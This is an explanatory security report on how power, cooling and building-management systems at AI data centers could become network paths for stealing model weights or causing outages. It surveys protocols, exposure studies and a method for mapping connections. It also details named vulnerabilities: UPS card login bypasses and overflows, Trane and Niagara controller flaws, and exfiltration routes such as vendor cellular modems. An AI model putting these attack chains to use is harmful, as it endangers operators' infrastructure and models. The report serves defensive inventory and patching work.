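# Building, Power and Grid Control Systems as Network Paths into AI Campuses

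## How the systems that power and cool an AI campus could lead to its weights

An AI campus is a site with one or more large data centers that train and run AI models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. The servers that hold the weights depend on other computers to control their power and cooling by tripping breakers, opening valves and setting pump speeds. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), and the facility network is the one or more networks that connect them. A weight-bearing network is any network from which a machine can read model weights or administer machines that can read them.

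Security guidance tends to cover either a data center's computing systems or the operational technology (OT) that powers and cools them, but not both. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cover computing and leave OT for power and cooling to a separate initiative. Cisco (2026), which sells industrial network equipment, covers the OT, which it calls "gray space", and lists vendor access and fragmented ownership among the reasons it is hard to secure. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, argues that protecting OT becomes more important when the attackers considered include capable states. Those states also have the patience to take an indirect route to a model, so it is worth knowing what the equipment is and how far its network connections extend.

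### From the grid connection to the rack

Power enters a campus at the point of interconnection. NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, defines a large load as a site behind one or more such points that could put the grid's reliability at risk. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) is voluntary but strongly recommends that these sites actively help keep the grid stable. In practice, that means data links to carry load readings and curtailment orders or requests, which a utility or grid operator issues to reduce a site's consumption.

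Transformers in the campus substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (rows of cabinets full of circuit breakers) routes the power to the buildings. The controller here is the protection relay, a small computer that measures current and voltage and trips a breaker when it detects a fault. It reports its measurements, the breaker's position and a record of each fault. It can open the breaker and, in many installations, close it. SEL's *Data Centers*, a relay maker's product page, describes an arrangement in which relays isolate the faulty part of the system and automation then balances the load using other sources. Relays and breakers can also coordinate directly through the IEC 61850 standard. ABB's *IEC 61850 simplifies data center power infrastructure* applies the same standard to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers that run a fixed control program,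 and to supervisory software (SCADA).

A transfer switch then selects mains or generator power, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load on batteries if the mains fails. Operators usually manage a UPS through a network card, which reports battery charge, load and the state of the mains. Depending on the model, the card also accepts commands to run a test, bypass the batteries or shut off the output. UPS systems can also affect the wider grid. According to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, they, along with cooling drives and backup-generation controls, can drop or restore a campus's demand during a brief disturbance, on a timescale that grid planners' models may not capture.

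The last breakers before the racks sit in remote power panels or in tap boxes on an overhead power rail, and power distribution units (PDUs) distribute power to racks or servers. NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification* (2025) calls for power and current readings on every circuit of every rack, taken from a meter in the tap box or panel if there is one and otherwise from the PDU's inlet. PDUs may also accept remote commands. Moxa, which sells network equipment for them, lists both remote control and remote status as requirements.

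Inside the rack, a power shelf converts the supply to direct current for the servers. Computing and building controls already overlap here. In NVIDIA's published leak response for its own systems, the cluster manager can cut the power shelf's output while the building management system (BMS) opens the breakers to the same rack. The cluster manager is the software that provisions and administers the compute nodes, and it runs on privileged machines called head nodes. The BMS is the central system that monitors and adjusts cooling, power and other building equipment.

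### From the cold plate to the outside air

Nearly all of that power becomes heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant absorbs the heat as it runs through cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit against the processors. Sensors on a valve at the rack report the coolant's supply and return temperatures, flow and pressure difference, and the BMS can isolate the rack by closing its valves.

The coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps liquid through this inner loop and passes its heat to an outer loop that serves the building. The CDU's controller reports temperatures, pressure, flow and whether the unit is running, and it can change the pump speed, valve positions and coolant temperature. The outer loop ends at chillers, which refrigerate the water, or at dry coolers, which blow outside air across coils. Their local controllers report water temperatures, fan or compressor state and alarms, and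 they start, stop and adjust the machines. Wrong commands to cooling equipment take effect only slightly more slowly than an open breaker. According to *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a survey of exposed industrial controllers by the security company TrendAI, overheating follows a cooling failure within minutes.

NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* shows how much of this ends up in one place. It covers 21 kinds of equipment, from generators and battery storage to individual dampers, and tells contractors to publish nearly every applicable reading from the equipment they install. Each power meter's description also includes what the meter feeds, so that software can reconstruct the electrical path from utility to rack. An intruder who could read the same messages could also map how power is distributed across the campus.

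### Three layers of control

Sensors, actuators and local controllers form the bottom layer. A relay or a CDU controller can generally do its basic job alone, which keeps a campus running when the software above it fails.

The middle layer is the BMS and the power monitoring system. The power monitoring system consists of the meters and software that record voltage, current and load from the utility feed down to the rack. Eaton's software for this can poll each device as often as once a second. At a real site, one system may do both jobs, even if designers draw the two separately. E Tech Group's *Integrating an Electrical Power Monitor System in Parallel with an Existing System* describes a social media company's campus where one older system did both and different buildings ran supervisory software from different vendors. The contractor had to install a new power monitoring system beside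 the old system because the client was not yet replacing the part that served as the BMS.

At the top are remote operations centers, cloud services and the vendors who log in to maintain their own machines. NIST warns that the risk of attack on building control systems rises significantly as owners integrate them with corporate networks and the cloud. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, says that for decades operators restricted or locked down data exchange between IT and OT by default. It believes many can no longer justify this, because dense AI equipment leaves them short of power and cooling and they need live data to find the limits. Schneider Electric's *AI Infrastructure and Liquid-cooled Controls Design* (2025), for example, describes a reference design that connects the BMS and power monitoring to NVIDIA's Mission Control, the software suite that contains the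 cluster manager.

Commands flow down through the layers, so an attacker who controls the BMS can operate the pumps without breaking into each pump controller.

### BACnet, Modbus and MQTT

Many of these devices use old protocols. BACnet, which was designed to let building equipment from different makers work together, dates from the late 1980s and became a standard in 1995. A BACnet device often responds to any query with its maker, its firmware version and a list of its sensors and actuators, as TrendAI notes. Modbus is older and simpler. It lets one machine read or write numbered registers on another, and a register might hold a temperature or the on/off state of a pump. In their basic forms, neither protocol verifies who sent a request or encrypts the reply, because their designers assumed that every device on the network could be trusted. Secured versions of both exist, but Claroty,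 another security company, found legacy protocols on more than 80% of the data center control, power monitoring and connected-sensor systems it examined. Gateways that convert serial Modbus to its network version send the same unprotected messages over ordinary network cable. At the campus in E Tech Group's account, the client wanted to replace BACnet connections with Modbus ones, which made the site more uniform but probably didn't improve authentication.

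MQTT devices instead send readings under named topics to a message broker, a server that passes each reading to the clients subscribed to its topic, so devices and clients never connect to each other directly. The broker can require a certificate, encrypt the connection and limit which clients may write to which topics, so MQTT can be much safer than the older protocols if it is set up that way. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the company's event bus for AI campuses, on which building equipment, grid interfaces and compute schedulers exchange messages. It specifies the older MQTT version 3.1.1 because BMS vendors overwhelmingly ship that version.

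These links are mostly for reporting, but they run both ways. Of the 29 kinds of value in NVIDIA's 2025 specification, the BMS writes 25, the cluster manager writes three, and both write the last, a heartbeat that shows the link is working. Two of the cluster manager's three are requests to cut off a rack's liquid or its electricity. Under NVIDIA's newer guide, an AI agent can also request a different coolant temperature, but the BMS decides whether to make the change. The guide advises contractors to check every request against preset limits.

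### Three kinds of harm

An intruder in the facility network might want to steal the weights, tamper with the cluster, or cut its power or cooling. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a model's confidentiality from its integrity, but then lists biased outputs among the results of exfiltration. Stealing the weights requires only read access, while changing how the deployed model behaves requires write access to the machines that store or run it. A stolen copy does not provide that access, although it may help an attacker look for weaknesses. An attacker who can command a breaker or a pump can cut power or cooling without access to any server. Cisco's account of the gray space is mainly about outages.

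Theft is the longest of the three undertakings. By this route it takes five steps:

1. A foothold in OT. The attacker gains control of some machine on the facility network, such as a BMS server, a UPS network card or a contractor's laptop.
2. A crossing to the weight-bearing network. This could be a broker that both sides use, a server with a connection to each network, or a firewall rule that someone opened for commissioning and forgot.
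3. Privileges there. Reaching a machine is not the same as controlling it. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into computing, storage, access and management zones, and the management zone is the prize, because its administrators configure the compute nodes, the storage and the user identities.
4. Access to readable weights. They sit in the storage zone and, while a model runs, in the memory of the accelerators. Encrypted files are of little use to a thief without the key, but an administrator of a machine that decrypts them may not need to steal it.
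5. A way out with enough capacity. Data can leave through the access zone, which connects the cluster to outside networks, or back through the facility network and a vendor's remote connection.

The last step is copying the weights out, and the time this takes depends on the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Copying it out would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Over a chiller's cellular modem that sustained 50 megabits per second, it would take about 44 hours, a delay a patient thief might well accept. Over a serial Modbus line at 19,200 bits per second, it would take 13 years.

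All five steps have to succeed, so a defender who reliably blocks any one of them stops theft by this route. But one weakness can supply several steps at once, so the risk can't be estimated by multiplying five independent probabilities. Under NVIDIA's setup instructions for Mission Control, every head node is a client of the BMS's broker. A serious flaw in that client software could let an attacker cross into the cluster and take control of its most privileged machines, completing steps two and three together. An insider who already has the weights might also use the facility network only to get them out, since a chiller vendor's connection may draw less notice than the monitored exits.

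Breaking a step protects less against the other harms. Tampering with the cluster requires the first three steps plus write access, so limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent it. An outage may require only the first step. A campus could close every crossing to the network that holds its weights and still have an outage if someone took over the BMS.

### Logical and physical barriers

The second step is the one that network design can block most directly, through segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and controlling what passes between them. A logical barrier does this with settings on shared equipment. A virtual local area network (VLAN) tags traffic so that one switch can carry several networks separately, and a firewall rule admits or blocks traffic by its address and type. Both are cheap and easy to change, but this also means that an administrator's mistake, a stolen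 password or a flaw in the device can remove them without any change to the cabling.

A physical barrier does not depend on settings in the same way. Networks with separate cables and switches share no device that could be misconfigured, unless someone connects a machine to both. A one-way gateway connects the two networks, but its hardware lets data travel in only one direction, typically with a light transmitter at one end of a fiber and only a receiver at the other.

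NVIDIA's published designs rely on logical barriers. For Mission Control, NVIDIA recommends a firewall around the broker and encrypted connections. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or forging messages, but it does not stop an intruder who already controls the BMS, which has valid credentials. The event bus puts its layers on separate server clusters, with gateways between them and rules about which topics may cross. The gateways NVIDIA describes do not filter topics, so enforcing those rules depends on the broker's own configuration.

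A physical barrier would remove some of the functions that these designs exist to provide. A one-way gateway that carried readings from the facility network to the cluster would stop weights from leaving through it, but it would also block the cluster manager's requests to isolate a leaking rack. An intruder in the BMS could still send any message through it to the cluster.

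## Finding every connection into the facility network

A firewall or one-way gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. If a chiller's maker has fitted a cellular modem inside the control cabinet, traffic through that modem bypasses both. Someone therefore has to list every connection into the facility network, including any the campus operator never ordered, before anyone designs a boundary.

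*Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes a general method of reading the documents, inspecting the equipment in person, surveying the network and keeping the results up to date. The guide is for operators of critical infrastructure, who mainly fear outages. An AI company also fears theft, so it has to look more closely at devices that hardly matter to cooling but could be a way into or out of the network. It makes sense to start with the sources that take little work and finish with the laborious one.

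### Drawings and contracts

Network drawings, equipment schedules and the address list from commissioning show which machines have network ports and where they are. Contracts often reveal more about outside connections. CISA suggests integrator agreements, vendor manuals and maintenance records as sources. A chiller warranty that includes remote diagnostics implies that the maker can connect to the chiller, and if the drawings show no such link, the discrepancy is worth investigating. Leases also matter because a landlord may run the power and cooling of a rented building, in which case the tenants inherit whatever security the landlord maintains, as TrendAI points out.

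Drawings show the intended design or, at best, what was there at handover. They leave out the router a technician added during a repair and the temporary link a contractor never removed. Contracts can also leave gaps. A service agreement may include monitoring without specifying whether the data leaves over the campus network or through a SIM card. Third parties can also bring in internet-facing equipment that never reaches the owner's inventory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*. The operator should ask every vendor and contractor for a written list of what they installed and how they connect to it.

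### Passive traffic capture

Many network switches can copy their traffic to a recording machine. The recorder sends nothing to the equipment, so it can't crash an old controller as an active scan might. An analyst can use the copies to list which machines communicate, which protocol they use, and which one starts the exchange. Basic BACnet and Modbus are unencrypted, so the recording also shows whether a machine only reads values or also changes them. In advice on refrigeration controls, US agencies recommend collecting traffic where devices keep no usable logs, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

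A capture contains only traffic that crossed the monitored switches while the recorder was on. A week's recording could miss a generator controller that reports only during its monthly test, or a vendor who logs in once a quarter. It would also miss serial Modbus lines, which don't pass through a switch, and a modem wired straight to a controller's spare port. Recording in every building for at least one full maintenance cycle can catch some of the infrequent connections, but not the serial lines or the modem.

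### Firewall and outbound connection records

A firewall's rules list the connections it allows, and its logs record the ones that took place. Port forwarding rules deserve a close look because they pass traffic from the internet to a particular machine inside the network. TrendAI advises checking for rules that lead to BACnet, Modbus and similar services, which people often set up years ago and forgot.

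Outbound connections are easier to overlook because many firewalls allow them by default. When a BMS server connects to its vendor's cloud service, the replies come back over the same connection and, depending on the software, can include commands and updates.

The operator should also check which of its equipment is visible from the public internet. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, reports official advice to check one's own internet addresses with search engines such as Shodan, which catalog machines that respond on the public internet. This works only for addresses that the operator knows are its own. According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of the roughly 134,000 exposed control-system hosts worldwide are on consumer and mobile networks, where registration records often name the telecommunications provider rather than the equipment's owner. Flare,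 a security company, reports in *427 or 4 Devices?* that it could tie only 11 of 564 exposed British hosts to a named organization from passive data. A campus's equipment could therefore be visible online with nothing to link it to the campus. A modem that only makes outbound connections may not appear in these searches.

The main limit of firewall records is simpler. They contain nothing about a connection that doesn't pass through the firewall.

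### The physical search

Most of the exposed control systems that TrendAI found were on business internet lines rather than enterprise data center networks. TrendAI attributes this to facilities teams, which often install building systems without the IT department and use whatever internet service is available at the loading dock or in the mechanical room.

Cellular modems are even harder to spot. CISA (2026) warned water utilities in July that attackers were targeting modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators, and that even utilities with mature security might have no record of them. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted that month, most commonly with a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. Data centers differ from water utilities,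 but they buy equipment and maintenance in much the same way.

The searchers have to open the equipment cabinets and check generators, switchgear, chillers, CDUs and battery containers for antennas, SIM cards and small routers that aren't on the drawings. They should also trace each telecom cable from the point where it enters the building, including the landlord's lines and any that serve contractors' site offices. They can quickly identify lines that belong to someone else by checking which ones are missing from the campus's bills.

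An operator that finds a contractor's modem on one chiller should check everything else that contractor installed, at every site. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) notes that several victims had similar network setups from third parties, which could let attackers repeat a successful attack on one customer against others.

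A search on foot can still miss a modem built into a controller's circuit board, although the model number and manual may reveal it. It will also miss a phone that a technician uses as a hotspot for an afternoon, and any device added after the search. CISA wants owners to update the inventory whenever they add or remove a device, even under emergency change authority. During an emergency repair, a contractor is likely to plug in a modem and leave it there.

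### What the map must record

In a device inventory, CISA gives high priority to 14 fields, including each device's protocols, open ports, user accounts and location. It ranks the device's owner as medium priority and its main communication method, such as wired, cellular or satellite, as low. To find connections as well as devices, an AI campus should give both fields high priority. A cellular link bypasses the firewall, and if nobody knows who owns a link, nobody can vouch for it or safely turn it off.

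The map also needs an entry for each connection, because one controller may have several. Each entry should record:

- the owner, meaning the person or company that can change or remove the connection;
- the direction, both which end opens the connection and which way data and commands can travel;
- the protocol, and whether it authenticates and encrypts;
- the privilege, from reading values to changing settings, reprogramming the device or administering the server;
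- the purpose, and who would notice if the connection stopped working.

The entry for direction should record which side opens the connection and which side can send commands, because a server that opens an outbound connection may accept commands over it. The entry for privilege should describe what the connection permits, which can be far more than people use it for. For example, a vendor who only reads temperatures over basic Modbus can often write to the same controller. A connection whose purpose nobody can explain is a candidate for removal, once staff have checked that no equipment depends on it.

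CISA calls listing ports and services extremely time-consuming, and there are thousands of devices to cover. It recommends starting with those that communicate beyond the OT perimeter. Where no firewall or similar control blocks such communication, the starting group includes every device.

### Claroty's count of indirect connections

Operators rarely publish such maps, so most evidence of how common these connections are comes from security companies. Claroty's *State of CPS Security* covers more than 750,000 devices at large data centers worldwide. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that run physical equipment.) Claroty's research group, Team82, found that few of the 174,577 infrastructure devices were directly exposed to the internet, but 18% were "one hop" from a system that was.

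| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away | Share one hop away, as Claroty rounds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDUs | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 | 41% |
| Cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 | 33% |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 | 20% |
| BMS | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 | 14% |
| All infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 | 18% |

A device is one hop away if it communicates with another system that has its own connection to the internet. For example, a PDU would count if it sent readings to a monitoring server that also contacted a vendor's cloud service. Claroty sometimes describes the second system as "internet-exposed" and sometimes as making risky outbound connections, but these are different. Anyone can try to log in to a server that accepts inbound connections from the internet. If the server only makes outbound connections, an attacker has to find another way to reach it, perhaps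 by compromising the cloud service.

One hop also doesn't prove a usable path. The attacker would have to take over the monitoring server and then use it to send the PDU a command it accepts. A PDU that only sends readings might accept no commands. Sending a command could be easy over basic Modbus, which has no authentication. But Claroty counted adjacent systems and reports no attempt to follow the paths, and its count doesn't cover the rest of the route, from the PDU to the machines that hold the weights. The count also leaves out devices two or three hops from the internet, so it can overstate or understate exposure.

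Some of Claroty's figures are inconsistent. It puts direct exposure at 0.4%, but its counts (993 of 174,577) give 0.57%. Facilities Dive, a trade publication, repeated the 0.4%. The exposure is tiny either way. The inconsistency in the BMS figures matters more. The table of one-hop devices uses a total of 39,335 and a later table uses 66,395, and Claroty doesn't explain the difference. The 14% holds only for the smaller total. If the same 5,410 devices were the only ones one hop away in the larger group, the share would be 8%.

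The wording also varies. Claroty's July 29 press release (Claroty, 2026) applies the 41% to PDUs that are "either directly exposed or one hop away", and Claroty's *Data Center Exposures and the Pathways Putting Data Center Assets at Risk* does much the same. The difference doesn't change the figure, because adding the 14 exposed PDUs still gives 41%.

The four kinds of equipment in the table account for only 281 of the 993 directly exposed devices. Claroty's infrastructure group also includes UPS units, fire protection and physical security systems, so an inventory should cover door controllers and fire panels as well as pumps and breakers.

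Claroty sells asset inventory, network protection and secure access products, and its recommendations closely match them. It also does not explain how it chose the sites, so the percentages may not hold for data centers in general, let alone AI campuses.

### TrendAI's scan near data centers

TrendAI used Shodan to search from the outside for building and industrial protocols within one kilometer of 1,063 US data centers, whose coordinates came from a *Business Insider* investigation. After filtering out decoys and false matches, it reported 6,300 devices. That figure counts each combination of device and port, across 3,991 internet addresses, so the number of separate machines may be smaller.

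Among data centers first permitted in 2021 or later, 13.1% had at least one exposed device nearby, compared with 4.9% of those first permitted before 2010. TrendAI suggests that the rush to build AI capacity may partly explain the difference.

The method can't support much of this, because an internet address doesn't include a location. Location databases rely on registration records, and a provider may register a whole block of addresses at a regional office or city center. TrendAI acknowledges this and gives the example of two controllers, one in Manhattan and one in the Bronx, that could both appear at City Hall. In its data, 5,788 devices (92%) fall into 15 clusters of coordinates near official city centers.

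A search within a kilometer of a data center therefore mostly tests whether the data center is that close to one of those points. The devices it finds could be in an office building across town. Many of the largest AI campuses are on former farmland or similar sites. Such a campus could have every chiller on the public internet, and the search could still miss them all because the provider registered its addresses somewhere else.

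The comparison by age has the same weakness. It found that 43 of 327 newer sites and 13 of 266 older ones were exposed. Chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that wide if each site were a separate observation, but sites near the same registration point share the same devices and count as exposed together. If developers since 2021 happened to build more often near a few of these points, the newer group would have a higher exposure rate even if its equipment were better protected.

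TrendAI argues that the limitation strengthens its core finding, since the devices are real and operate in the same markets as data centers. Somebody should take the devices offline, but they are evidence about building controls in American cities rather than data centers specifically. The best evidence about data centers is a group of 16 devices from Vertiv and Liebert, which specialize in data center power and cooling, though these could also be in a hospital's server room. Like Claroty, TrendAI has a commercial interest, and it repeatedly promotes its own Vision One platform in its recommendations.

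### A small map with one modem missing

Suppose that the staff of a small, imaginary campus have read the drawings, captured traffic and checked the firewall. The BMS, power monitoring and chiller controls share one facility network, and the map looks like this:

| Connection | Owner | Direction | Protocol | Privilege | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMS server to chiller controller | Facilities team | BMS opens it; commands go to the chiller | BACnet | Read and change settings | Adjust cooling |
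| BMS server to message broker | Facilities team | BMS opens it; messages go both ways | Encrypted MQTT | Publish readings, receive requests | Share cooling data |
| Head node to message broker | Cluster team | Head node opens it; messages go both ways | Encrypted MQTT | Receive readings, publish requests | Isolate leaking racks |
| Power monitoring server to vendor's cloud | Power vendor | Server opens it; readings go out | HTTPS through the firewall | Upload readings | Energy reports |

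The power vendor's upload is the only outside connection. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that any intruder from the internet has to come through the campus firewall, and that tightly limiting this connection would protect the rest of the network.

Then someone opens the chiller cabinet and finds a cellular modem on the controller's second network port. The chiller's manufacturer owns the modem and uses it for warranty service, with permission to reprogram the controller. The four original rows are still correct, but the conclusion was wrong because the modem creates a possible route from the mobile network to the chiller controller, the BMS server, the broker and the head node that bypasses the firewall.

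An intruder on that route would still have to use the chiller controller to take over the BMS server, then exploit a weakness in the head node's software. If the chiller had signaled to the BMS through on/off contacts instead of a network cable, the route would have ended at the chiller. A thief who had reached the weights in some other way, and could move them as far as the chiller controller, could also send them out through the modem.

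The earlier checks had little chance of finding the chiller's modem. The drawings show the chiller with a single cable, the modem's traffic crosses neither the monitored switches nor the firewall, and any public address it has belongs to the phone company. The only clue was a line about remote diagnostics in the warranty. If the campus has other chillers from the same maker, the staff should expect to add more rows.

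## Known flaws in building, cooling and power equipment

A map of connections shows which machines an intruder could reach, and flaws in those machines partly determine what the intruder could do there. A publicly reported flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog. For industrial equipment, CISA often also publishes an advisory listing the affected versions, a severity score and the maker's fix. Most readers of these advisories want to keep equipment running, but someone protecting model weights also needs to know whether an attacker could use a flaw to turn the equipment into a base for attacking other machines.

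### How to read an advisory

The severity score is the most prominent number in an advisory, but it is one of the less useful ones here. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or above is critical. The base score reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much control it gives, but doesn't account for where the device is. A flaw in a UPS card gets the same score whether the card is on an isolated network or directly connected to a head node. The vector, the string of abbreviations beside the score, is more informative because it records the assumptions behind the score.

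The first thing to check about a flaw is the access it requires. Its CVSS vector shows whether an attacker can come in over a network (AV:N) or has to be on an adjacent network (AV:A), already on the machine (AV:L) or physically present (AV:P), and whether they need a login. CISA's label "exploitable remotely" means exploitable over some network, which may or may not be the internet. The advisory text often adds a condition that staff can check on their own devices, such as whether a service that is off by default has been turned on.

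Flaws also differ in what the attacker gains. Some only let an attacker change a setting or crash the device, which may be enough for an outage. Others allow code execution, so the attacker can run their own programs on the device. A UPS card is a small computer with a network connection, and an attacker who can run code on it can scan other machines, try stolen passwords and relay traffic. The connection map shows how far the attacker could get from there. The three fields in CVSS version 4 for harm to other systems are a poor guide. For a Vertiv UPS card, CISA entered "none" in all three, although the card can switch off everything the UPS supplies.

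It also matters whether the firmware is signed. The manufacturer signs firmware with a private key, and the device uses the matching public key to reject any file the manufacturer didn't sign. Without this check, anyone who can reach the update function can install altered firmware that survives a restart. Signing doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in genuine firmware, though a restart may then be enough to remove the attacker. Advisories seldom mention signing unless its absence is the flaw, so the operator usually has to ask the manufacturer.

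Finally, operators need to know whether staff can install the fix without an outage. Updating monitoring software may leave staff without readings for an hour, while updating the machine that carries the load may require switching it to bypass or shutting it down.

### UPS units and their network cards

The best-known UPS flaws are TLStorm, a set of three that the security company Armis found in Smart-UPS units from APC, which belongs to Schneider Electric. Armis (2022) gave two of them a severity score of 9.0. Both are in the encrypted connection that newer units open to Schneider's cloud, and they let an attacker run code on the UPS without a login, in one case by posing as the cloud service. Because the UPS opens the connection itself, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic might not stop these attacks.

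The remaining flaw was that the firmware was unsigned. According to Armis' *TLStorm*, APC encrypted its firmware, but every unit of a model used the same key, and anyone who owned a unit could extract it. Encryption with a shared key doesn't prove who wrote a file, so the UPS accepted firmware that Armis had made. Depending on the model, altered firmware could arrive through the cloud, over the local network or on a USB drive. In its lab, Armis used the flaws to make a UPS go up in smoke. It also warned that altered firmware could give an attacker lasting access to a network.

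The affected versions vary by model and, for cloud-connected units, include 04.5 and earlier in the SMT series and 04.2 and earlier in the SMC series. The next releases, 04.6 and 04.3, fixed the cloud connection but only partly fixed the signing flaw. Smart-UPS units are small for a data hall, but a campus could easily have some in its network closets or site offices.

Team82 has more recently studied network cards for Vertiv's Liebert UPS systems. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (2025) covers two flaws, both scored 9.8, in RDU101 cards up to version 1.9.0.0 and IS-UNITY cards up to 8.4.1.0. Vertiv fixed them in RDU101 version 1.9.1.2_0000001 and IS-UNITY version 8.4.3.1_00160.

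One flaw in a UPS network card lets anyone who can reach its web interface bypass the login for some functions, including configuration uploads and firmware upgrades. Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* describes how Team82 used this flaw to replace the unknown password on a second-hand card and log in. An attacker who did the same could send the "output OFF" command, which cuts power to everything connected to the UPS, and one card may manage several UPS units.

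The other flaw is a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has reserved memory for. It could let an attacker run code on the card, which is a small Linux computer. CISA scored the overflow 9.8 on the assumption that the attacker needs no login, but Team82 found that it does require one, which the login bypass provides. The 9.8 therefore describes the two flaws used together. The overflow alone would score 8.8 if it required an ordinary login and had the same effects.

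For theft, the overflow matters more than the power command, especially if the UPS is connected to computing systems. Claroty notes that some UPS makers integrate their equipment with virtualization software such as VMware vSphere, so that a UPS can shut down virtual machines in order during a power failure. Staff should find out whether any card on the campus has permission to do this and where it stores the credentials. Team82 doesn't report whether the cards verify firmware signatures, so staff should also ask Vertiv. If the cards don't, the login bypass alone could allow an attacker to install altered firmware.

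The card is an add-on, so updating it should interrupt monitoring rather than power, though it would be sensible to try one unit first. Delay is harder to justify now than when the fix came out. CISA said in May 2025 that it knew of no exploitation, but in June 2026 Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) announced the full technical account, which attackers can also read.

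### Cooling controllers and building management software

The same day, Claroty released research on five flaws in the Trane Tracer SC+, a controller that supervises heating, ventilation and cooling equipment in data centers and other buildings. These flaws are an example of why ranking by score can mislead.

The highest-scoring flaw, at 8.1, is in a remote login that Trane provides for its own technicians, and it gives an attacker root access, meaning full control of the device. The controller issues a challenge and expects a matching response, but Claroty found that anyone who knows the method can calculate the response without a secret. The attack works only if someone has turned on the SSH remote login service, which is off by default. A technician could have turned it on during a repair and left it on. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28252* rates the flaw 9.2 under CVSS version 4, so it is "high"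 in one version and "critical" in the other.

A flaw that scores only 5.8 can be exploited even when SSH is off. The controller's web server gives out information without a login, including a list of connected equipment and, in some cases, floor plans. CISA rates this as a minor loss of confidentiality with no effect on operation, but Claroty reports that an attacker could also communicate with the connected equipment through the controller. If so, at a site where SSH is off, this flaw could be more useful to an attacker than the one scored 8.1, both for mapping the building network and for disrupting cooling.

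Another flaw, scored 7.5, lets an attacker crash the main server program without logging in, which interrupts the controller's web and BACnet services. The last two, scored 6.8 and 5.8, are credentials and encryption keys that Trane built into its products. Some of the credentials are the same in every device worldwide, so an attacker who extracts them from one controller has them for all the others.

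Claroty gives two figures for the last affected version, 5.20.1362 and 6.2. CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026) sets a later limit and covers more products. The affected versions it lists are Tracer SC+ and Tracer Concierge before 6.3.2310, and the older Tracer SC before 4.4 SP7. CISA's limits are safer to use. Trane fixed the first three flaws in Tracer SC+ version 6.30.2313. For the built-in credentials and keys, CISA lists only added security controls, some of them in Trane's cloud, so the operator can't confirm that fix by checking a version number.

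Tridium, part of Honeywell, makes the Niagara Framework, software that joins building equipment from many makers into one system. Nozomi Networks' *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Tridium Niagara Framework* describes 13 flaws, which Tridium grouped under ten CVE numbers. The report appears to have come out in July 2025, based on coverage in The Hacker News (2025). Nozomi found the flaws in version 4.13, and Tridium confirmed that they also affect versions 4.10u10 and earlier and 4.14u1 and earlier. Tridium has released patches.

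The ten scores range from 4.1 to 7.7. None is critical, so someone who patches only flaws above 9.0 would leave all of these in place. But Nozomi Networks combined the flaw that scores 4.1 with one that scores 7.2 to take complete control of a Niagara device. Nozomi lists two preconditions, that the attacker can intercept the device's traffic and that the device sends its logs to another machine without encryption. The attack it describes also requires an administrator to open a malicious link, which it does not list as a precondition.

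Sending logs to a central server is normally good security practice, so a careful operator may meet the second condition by accident. Niagara's security dashboard shows a warning when the log connection is unencrypted, and turning on encryption breaks this chain even on an unpatched system. Staff who suspect an intrusion should also replace the device's certificate, because the attack yields its private key, which an attacker could still use after the patch is installed.

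### Power and data center management software

In 2023 the security company Trellix examined two power-management products. Its paper *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* reports four flaws in CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise software, with severity scores from 6.7 to 7.5, and five in Dataprobe's iBoot PDU, with scores from 6.7 to 9.8. In each product, an attacker could bypass the login and then use a second flaw, open only to logged-in users, to run commands. CyberPower fixed its software in version 2.6.9, and Dataprobe fixed the PDU in firmware 1.44.08042023.

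Trellix warned that attackers could use such products to spread malware across thousands of servers or to spy on their owners. It presents evidence that attackers could control the two products, but raises the spread to servers only as a possibility. According to Data Center Dynamics, the PDU flaws could give access to customers' IT hardware if the operator hadn't properly segmented it from building systems. An attacker could cut power through a PDU even if the operator had segmented them properly.

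The 2025 flaws in Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure IT Data Center Expert are a clearer example of how an attacker could gain a base inside a data center's network. This monitoring software collects readings, alerts and camera images from equipment around a data center. CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxture IT Data Center Expert* (2025) lists six flaws in version 8.3 and earlier, with severity scores from 6.8 to 10.0. KoreLogic, which found the flaws, combined the 10.0 flaw with another to get root access to the server without a login, as described in its *Schneider Electric EcoStruxure IT Data Center Expert Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2025). The server trusted any machine that claimed to be one of its monitoring cameras.

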